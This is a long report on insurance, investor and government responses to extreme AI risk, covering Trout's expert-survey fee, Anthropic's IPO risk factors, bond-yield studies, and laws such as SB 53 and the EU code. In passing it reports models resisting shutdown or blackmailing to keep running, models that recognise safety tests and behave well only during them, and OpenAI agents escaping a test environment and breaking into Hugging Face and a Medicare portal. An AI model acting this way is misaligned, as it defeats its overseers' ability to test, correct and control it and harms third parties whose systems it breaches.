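Catastrophe bonds are another way to provide compulsory cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from a developer. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, some or all of the investors' money goes toward the losses. This would bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but it has the same problem as the mutual, since the bonds can't cover losses larger than the amount invested.

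### A fee set by surveying experts

Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks has a design that takes extinction into account directly. The government would act as a compulsory insurer for developers that train models above a certain size, and would charge them before each training run. The fee would work as follows:

1. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
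2. Experts, including some at the AI companies, estimate how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power.
3. The developer pays a fee based on the probability and the harm.
4. The government uses the money for purposes such as safety research, and covers the developer's losses if a survivable disaster happens.

If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the fee would be $80 billion. The expected cost is the same as under Weil's proposal, but the developer is certain to pay it, and pays in advance, without anyone having to wait for a near miss or win a lawsuit.

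The scheme is worthless as insurance against extinction, because governments couldn't pay a claim either. But it still works as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Such a tax changes people's behavior even if the victims never receive the money. If a $10 billion safety project would halve the risk, for example, the developer would save $40 billion in fees by doing it. Nate Soares's "apocalypse insurance" is a similar idea, in which developers would compensate people in advance for putting them in danger.

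The size of the fee is a serious problem. At the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, about one in 20,000 a year, the industry would owe $4 trillion a year. Counting only American lives would reduce this to about $170 billion, which is still more than the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. They took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year. At Hubinger's estimate, counting lives worldwide, the fee would be over $800 trillion a year, which would amount to a ban. A ban might be right if the estimate were correct, but whether anyone could build frontier AI would depend largely on the survey.

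### Why would the experts tell the truth?

The experts would need a reason to answer honestly, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction. Trout suggests paying them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

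score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and experts also earn more for accurate predictions.

The method relies on people's own opinions influencing what they expect others to think. Suppose experts can call a risk "high" or "low", and the evidence is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If it is alarming, 60 percent of experts privately think the risk is high, compared with only 20 percent if it is reassuring. Everyone knows these odds and percentages. An expert who thinks the risk is high takes this as a sign that the evidence is alarming, and expects 50 percent of the others to agree. An expert who thinks the risk is low expects only 33 percent of the others to call it high.

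If the evidence is alarming, 60 percent say "high" when the average prediction was about 43 percent, so "high" earns a positive score. If it is reassuring, "low" does. Using natural logarithms and assuming that everyone else is honest, an expert can expect these scores:

| Private opinion | Says "high" | Says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| The risk is low | −0.28 | +0.05 |

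Both kinds of expert do better by telling the truth, even if they think they are in the minority.

Developers have a reason to lie because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout's best solution is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone caught coordinating answers.

These measures can make experts answer honestly, but the experts could still share the same mistake. The payments can't reveal it because they depend only on what other experts say. The wording of the question could also affect the answers, as it did when members of the public gave far lower estimates in odds than in percentages. A thousandfold difference would change an $80 billion fee to $80 million or $80 trillion. Trout calls for more testing of the method, which would be necessary before anyone used it for this purpose.

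The fee might also reward too few kinds of precautions. Trout criticizes the government's old nuclear fee because it depended on a plant's maximum power, so operators couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely. A fee based mainly on computing power would have a similar flaw. Developers would train smaller models, but they would gain little from making a large one safer unless the survey covered their precautions.

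Trout would spend some of the money on research through a matching formula that favors projects with many supporters. In its basic form, the formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million in total, but if one developer gives the whole $4 million, it receives only $4 million. This gives developers a reason to support research that also helps their rivals.

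### Lessons from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can do most of this. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that more than two decades of cyber insurance did little to make customers more secure.

One reason is a lack of data. Companies usually didn't have to report attacks and often kept them secret, so insurers couldn't tell how common they were or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI incidents to be at least as hard to count, especially when nobody knows whether AI played a part.

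Trout replies that insurers priced the total risk fairly well. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32 percent of premiums. He blames most of the later surge on the pandemic. But this shows that insurers protected themselves, partly by limiting what they covered, which they could do without making their customers safer.

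Insurers can also model a risk that has produced few claims. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect reactors, and life insurers had planned for pandemics before COVID-19. But business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers handle uncertain risks reasonably well once they have thought of them. This is somewhat reassuring about AI risks that people already discuss. But nuclear insurers' long record of profits is weak evidence that they price risk accurately, because a rare disaster may not have happened yet.

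According to Trout and colleagues, AI also changes too quickly for insurers to start with small policies and learn from claims. They suggest setting premiums partly by testing AI systems directly, much as a cyber insurer might hire someone to try to break into a customer's network. This would help with ordinary mistakes but, like other safety tests, it could miss hidden goals. A model that recognizes the test could behave well during it and earn its developer a discount without being any safer.

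Schwarcz and Wolff's second complaint is that cyber insurers inspect customers mostly through long questionnaires, which miss important technical details, and then set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore pay no less for coverage. An insurer that wants a closer look risks losing the customer to a less demanding competitor.

Trout answers that an insurer can insist on a precaution even if it can't calculate the right discount. Cyber insurers required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity after the password), and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with helping to make it standard. The proposed mutual would also have no competitor to undercut it and few enough customers to inspect each one closely. This is a good answer for precautions that people already know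 how to check, but nobody has an equally simple fix for a misaligned AI system.

Insurers can save money by reducing lawsuits instead of accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how cyber insurers bring in lawyers soon after an attack, partly to keep information out of later court cases. As a result, even the insurers may never learn which defenses failed. An AI developer's insurer could do the same after a near miss and hide the evidence that other developers need.

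Strict liability would give developers less reason to hide carelessness, because victims wouldn't have to prove it. But under Weil's proposal, a developer could still save hundreds of billions of dollars by hiding how close it came to catastrophe. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require companies to report incidents. Mandatory reporting would also give insurers better data, so it complements most of these designs.

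### Do government backstops encourage carelessness?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers largely stopped offering affordable terrorism cover. Congress created a program under which the government pays part of their losses from a very large attack. The program charges nothing in advance, but if it pays out, the government can recover money through roughly flat charges that don't depend on how risky each insurer's policies were.

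Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky that compared this program with those in other developed countries and found signs of moral hazard among American insurers.

Trout replies that the government would probably help after a major disaster whether or not it had promised to. An explicit program at least lets the government ask for something in return, and the terrorism and nuclear programs both led companies to carry more private insurance. Charging more for greater risks would reduce the moral hazard further, but governments often set these prices badly, as America's flood insurance program shows.

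An AI backstop could easily repeat the terrorism program's mistake. If the government covered everything above $2 billion for free, a developer and its mutual would share the cost of the first $2 billion of damage and have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that. The survey-based fee would charge them for the risk of that larger damage too, but it would only work if the government set it high enough to affect their decisions and kept it there when the companies complained.

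## How do investors treat the risk?

When neither an insurer nor the government covers an AI developer's losses, the developer's shareholders bear them, up to the value of their shares. In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The company had to disclose the risks to future shareholders, and it included existential risk among them.

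### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus has 335 pages, and 93 of them describe risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages to describe risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In its best-known warning, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponized them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

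Anthropic also warned that its models could "resist shutdown", break into other companies' systems, or use "blackmail" to keep themselves running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic relies on its current models to help build later ones, and it warned that a flaw could pass from one generation to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". The Reuters reporters Wang and Soni read a September draft in which Anthropic said that models' awareness of its tests significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

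Insurance might not protect the shareholders either. Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes a further warning of "potentially significant uninsured losses". This is consistent with Trout's estimate that no company can get more than about $20 billion of cover.

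But shareholders' losses have a limit too. If damages exceeded what Anthropic is worth, about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, the shares would be worthless, and their owners would lose no more in a disaster ten times larger. Shareholders therefore have the same problem as an insurer with a $2 billion limit, though their limit is much higher.

### Why companies list unlikely risks

Lawyers call each of these warnings a risk factor. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the company left out something material, even if it didn't intend to deceive them. A clear warning makes such a lawsuit much harder to win.

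This gives companies a reason to warn about events they consider unlikely. Suppose Anthropic saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would halve its share price. Investors who had bought $81 billion of shares without a warning might sue for about $40 billion, so omitting the warning would have an expected cost of about $40 million, while including it takes one paragraph. Anthropic would write the same paragraph if it thought the chance was one in five, so readers can't tell from the warning how likely Anthropic thinks the accident is.

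The argument is weaker for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors of possible human extinction, so Anthropic was not copying standard wording. But Anthropic still had an ordinary legal reason to mention the danger. Its researcher Hubinger had publicly put it at more than 10 percent over ten years. If Anthropic had omitted it and its shares had later fallen because governments started acting on such estimates, buyers could have complained that the company hid what its own staff were saying.

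A company's spending is better evidence of its beliefs than its disclosures are. In the September draft, Anthropic didn't say how much it spends on safety research, and it called the returns on that spending uncertain. Earlier that month, it had said that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That share seems low for a company that takes extinction seriously, but one would also expect it from a worried company in a race, because customers pay for new models and rivals keep releasing them.

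The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus. He points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Before the filing, The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in business terms such as regulation, reputation and liability, and it largely did. For instance, after warning that AI might advance too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard new models, Anthropic added that this could hurt its business.

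Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to include the risk, and the people selling the shares had a reason to make it sound manageable, but both reasons depend little on how large the risk is.

Shareholders who disagreed with Anthropic's approach to safety could do little to change it. Mowshowitz explains that one special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, while a separate trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors value the shares less.

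Nobody can yet compare Anthropic's warnings with OpenAI's. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and in November it was still considering a 2027 listing.

### What the demand for shares reveals

Investors bought shares despite the warnings. On November 18, Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million shares, up from the 825 million first planned. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that investors placed orders worth roughly $500 billion, nearly seven times the amount on offer. Anthropic has not confirmed that figure.

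Some of this demand did not reflect investors' opinions of Anthropic. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports an estimate that index funds, which buy whatever stocks are in the index they track, would take about 28 percent of the shares. Investors also often order more shares than they want in a popular IPO because they expect to receive only a fraction of their order. Even so, many people clearly wanted to own part of the company.

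Investors could prefer Anthropic shares to bonds and still think extinction quite likely. Suppose an investor has $100 to invest for ten years. If humanity survives, bonds will return $150 and Anthropic shares $200 on average. If there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, the expected values fall to $135 and $180. The shares are still worth a third more than the bonds, as they would be if the chance of extinction were 50 percent. Mowshowitz similarly says that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds "perform identically".

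Short selling an AI company's shares can't protect an investor against human extinction. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and profits by buying them back later for less, but after extinction nobody would be alive to buy back the shares or spend the profit.

Refusing to buy the shares would make little difference to the danger. Someone who invests $10,000 provides about one eight-millionth of what Anthropic raised, and there were so many orders that another buyer would have taken those shares.

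We can learn more from share prices about disasters that investors would survive. An accident that led governments to shut down Anthropic's models would ruin its shareholders while leaving other investments intact, so anyone who expected one should have offered less than $83 a share. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research similarly told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question about misbehaving models is whether they will limit the company's growth. Most of the investors' worries reported in the press were about spending. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), these included the cost of developing AI and the debt used to fund new data centers.

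### The interest-rate test

A belief in extinction affects how much people save, but not whether they choose shares or bonds. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes a test of investors' beliefs based on this effect. If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save, which leaves less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest.

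The relevant figure is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. A standard formula called the Ramsey rule relates it to people's expectations:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If ρ and g are both 1 percent and σ is 1, the real interest rate is 2 percent.

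The discount rate includes the chance of not being there to enjoy the money. Hubinger's estimate is equivalent to an annual hazard of about 1.05 percent, which would raise ρ from 1 to 2.05 percent and the real interest rate from 2 to 3.05 percent. The reason is easy to see from the lender's side. Someone who would lend $100 today for $102 next year now has only a 98.95 percent chance of collecting. To be equally well off on average, the lender needs $102 ÷ 0.9895, or about $103.08. (The extra three cents come from compounding.)

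The effect on long-term bonds is large. At a real rate of 2 percent, a promise of $100 in 30 years is worth about $55 today. The added hazard means a 27 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect, which lowers the value to about $40. Smaller estimates of the risk would be harder to see in the bond market. The safety leaders' median would add about 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate, and the superforecasters' estimate would add 0.005 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

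Very good news about AI would raise interest rates, as very bad news would, because people who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save now. Under the same assumptions, growth of 30 percent a year would mean a real interest rate of 31 percent. It's therefore impossible to tell from high rates alone whether investors expect extinction or abundance, but low rates are some evidence that they expect neither.

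Unlike the risk of extinction, the risk of a survivable disaster such as a depression or a war usually lowers interest rates, because people tend to save more to prepare for it. An investor who expects AI to severely damage the economy without killing anyone may want more government bonds, while one who expects extinction should want fewer.

It is uncertain whether people save less when they expect the world to end. Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence, so they relied on studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in the future when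 they expect to die sooner, but bond traders have only other people's conflicting guesses about AI, which are much less certain than a genetic diagnosis.

### Have real interest rates risen?

At the end of 2022, investors could lend to the American government for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. Investors who thought the market was wrong could bet that rates would rise. Unlike a bet against Anthropic's shares, this bet could pay off before any catastrophe, as soon as enough people became worried.

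Anyone who made that bet has done well. By mid-July 2026, the 30-year real rate was 3.05 percent, the highest since the government reintroduced 30-year inflation-protected bonds in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). That happens to match the rate the Ramsey rule gave above with Hubinger's hazard included. If fear of extinction caused the whole rise since 2022, investors would now put the risk at about 1.4 percent a year, or 13 percent over a decade.

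High real interest rates can have much more ordinary causes than fear of extinction, however. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real rates jumped after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and again after the war with Iran began. A Reuters columnist attributes high long-term rates partly to companies' enormous investments in AI. The 30-year real rate also reached 4.4 percent between 1998 and 2001, when hardly anyone was worried about AI, and it rose from below zero to 1.6 percent in the last nine months of 2022. Because other causes can move rates this much, the level of rates can't show whether investors put the risk of extinction at 1 percent a year or at zero.

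### Bond yields around AI releases

A more precise approach is to look at how markets react to AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies the yields on US government bonds, which are the returns buyers receive at the current price. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors saw each release as a step toward either extinction or abundance, yields should have risen.

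Bond yields fell rather than rose around the 30 AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline came mostly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier. Yields changed little around the other 13, when the date moved later.

Andrews and Farboodi checked in two ways whether this could be luck. They chose random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how often yields moved as much. They also kept the real release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days. The second check needs bond data from long after each release, so it covers only the first 22 releases, up to early July 2025. These are the P values after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested:

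| Releases | Test | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| First 22 | Shifted data | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier (among the first 22) | Shifted data | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI forecast moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| AGI forecast moved later (among the first 22) | Shifted data | 1.000 | 1.000 |

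This is fairly good evidence that impressive releases coincide with falling yields, though it is weaker over the longer period. The result also held when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single release. The reason yields fell is much less clear.

Taken literally, the simplest economic model implies that each release either lowered the growth investors expected or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the second explanation adds up to a drop of 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate at least that high, equivalent to about 26 percent over a decade, and then lower it as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the numbers look surprisingly large.

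Their data also contain direct evidence against this explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk can't affect the price of one relative to the other. For longer-term bonds, that relative price changed around the time of the releases, so something else must have caused at least part of the change.

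One possibility is that AI makes some people richer and others more anxious. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the safe interest rate could fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year. The owners of risky assets get most of the gains, while the people who buy safe bonds may expect to earn less from work. A related explanation is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save more of their money and so push rates down. Both explanations would be more convincing if share prices had jumped around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 index or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some of the gains may have gone to the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded then.

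The theory depends heavily on its assumptions. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that expecting such AI could push interest rates up.

Another explanation is that faster growth would help the government repay its debts, which makes its bonds safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose this in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If they were right, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price changed little. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That difference might fit the explanations based on who gets the profits, but it is hard to explain by a general fear of AI.

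Market reactions to model releases are a poor test of whether investors fear extinction, because a more capable model also changes expectations about jobs, profits and growth. Reactions to warnings and accidents, such as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 or Coxon's resignation in September, would be a better test. If one of these events had persuaded investors to raise their estimate of extinction risk from the safety leaders' 0.39 percent a year to Hubinger's 1.05 percent, long-term real interest rates should have risen by about 0.7 percentage points within days, a change bond traders would almost certainly have noticed.

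## How have governments and other public institutions responded?

Governments can order AI developers to take precautions that insurers and shareholders can only request. By early December 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force for the most capable models, and New York's were about to take effect. An official could support any of these rules without believing that AI might kill everyone. The rules mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological weapons, and they apply even to disasters that nearly everyone would survive.

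| Measure | Danger it names | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence itself | Stop building it, and pause advanced AI | Bill in Congress |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Assess each risk and reduce it to an acceptable level | Voluntary way to comply with binding rules |
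| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Similar, but report within 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| June 2026 executive order | Cyberattacks | Give the government early access to models | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Models that hack or misbehave | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary, first deadlines December 31 |
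| New York's chatbot law for minors | Emotional manipulation, self-harm | Restrict harmful chatbot behavior | Starts June 1, 2027 |

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The legislature said that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

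A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, because a model did one of these things:

1. It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
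3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

A billion dollars exceeds the threshold for an insurance catastrophe but is only a fiftieth of the $50 billion threshold for a societal-scale risk. Extinction would also qualify because it would kill more than 50 people, but a developer has the same duties whether its model might kill 51 people or everyone.

Large developers must publish and follow a plan for finding and reducing these risks. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments. Every three months or so, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids releasing a dangerous model only if the developer's own plan does. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

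New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An earlier bill, described in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and large developers must register with the state and pay for their own oversight. The new office that supervises them is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates New York's insurers.

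Illinois will add independent audits at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the three state laws a de facto national standard (*New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). California may go further. On November 18 it published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

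A federal law could still override these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress had passed no statute overriding them by November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

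### Would OpenAI have had to report its breaches?

Both state laws require developers to report four categories of "critical safety incidents". Three of the categories apply only if someone died or was hurt, or if a catastrophic risk led to harm. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and no one has reported close to $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. The Medicare agent probably doesn't fit, because it got around a website's blocks rather than OpenAI's. The Hugging Face case is closer, since those agents escaped OpenAI's own test environment. But the law excludes behavior during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and lawyers could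 argue about whether that test was also designed to elicit an escape.

The reporting deadlines in California and New York may not have helped, because they apply only to incidents that count as reportable under each state's law. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after finding it, while California's limit is 15 days and New York's is three. This gap is serious for anyone worried about extinction, because the most useful warnings come from incidents that hurt nobody, and those may not have to be reported.

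Insurers won't learn much from the reports either. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Secrecy may make developers more willing to admit mistakes, but underwriters won't be able to look up which developer made them.

### Loss of control in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers that follow the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

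For each risk, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. It repeats these steps until every risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that this process will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

This is closer to the existential argument than California's law is, because a developer must consider loss of control even if it can't point to 50 likely victims. Its weak point is the word "acceptable", since a developer might accept a one in a million chance of a loss of control that kills everyone, even though that is the risk used to calculate the $80 billion in Weil's example.

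The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

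Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when the Act's enforcement powers began. The European Commission still sent its first binding requests for information soon afterward, on August 29. Some of them covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

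### The White House Accord

American federal policy relies on promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

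Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including by ensuring that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee would receive both sets of findings. The stated aims were a "positive future" and the trust of customers and the public.

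The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced these:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

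Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish anything. It also doesn't establish a common test method or a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a lenient auditor and holding one meeting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

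The accord could still be useful. An auditor who sees a model before release may find problems the developer missed, and an insurer could ask to see the audit before offering cover. The signers agreed that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law. That would be easier once six companies had shown they could carry them out.

An executive order from June, which has a narrower purpose, asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release, mainly because such models can find security flaws in other people's software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft had asked for 90 days, and that the final order rules out mandatory licensing. A review just before release makes sense for preventing cyberattacks by customers, but it comes late for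 preventing loss of control, which can happen during internal testing, as the Hugging Face breach did.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Newsweek reported that Sanders, speaking in the Senate in early December, called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a ban.

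Of these measures, the bill fits the existential argument best. It mentions superintelligence, which a law against biased hiring software or deepfakes wouldn't need to do, and it proposes a ban, which a company can't avoid by buying insurance or paying compensation.

The bill's main difficulty is defining what to ban before anyone has built it. A ban that applies only once a system is clearly superintelligent may come too late, but one based on earlier warning signs may also cover useful products, and Reason claimed in a headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. That is easier to define, but AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so legislators would have to decide how much human involvement exempts a system from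 the ban.

### The Security Council and the Pope

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a worldwide slowdown in advanced AI on safety grounds, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). Amodei also addressed the UN Security Council in 2026. The Council takes positions through resolutions and formal statements, so his speech is evidence of what he wants governments to do, but not that the Council accepts his argument.

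Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News, the pope told AI scientists on October 30 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He said that many of the right principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

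The Pope's objection doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. It would still apply if an AI system chose military targets more accurately than any officer, because nobody would be responsible for the killing. Someone worried about extinction might object only if the system could turn against people. But both views support some of the same rules, such as keeping weapons under human control. Human control would also slow gradual disempowerment, because governments would still need people to give the orders.

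### How fast should the companies go?

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their explicit reason is loss of control: The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

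OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining the limit in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 3. An agreement could forbid companies from going below a set perplexity until they had met the safety conditions.

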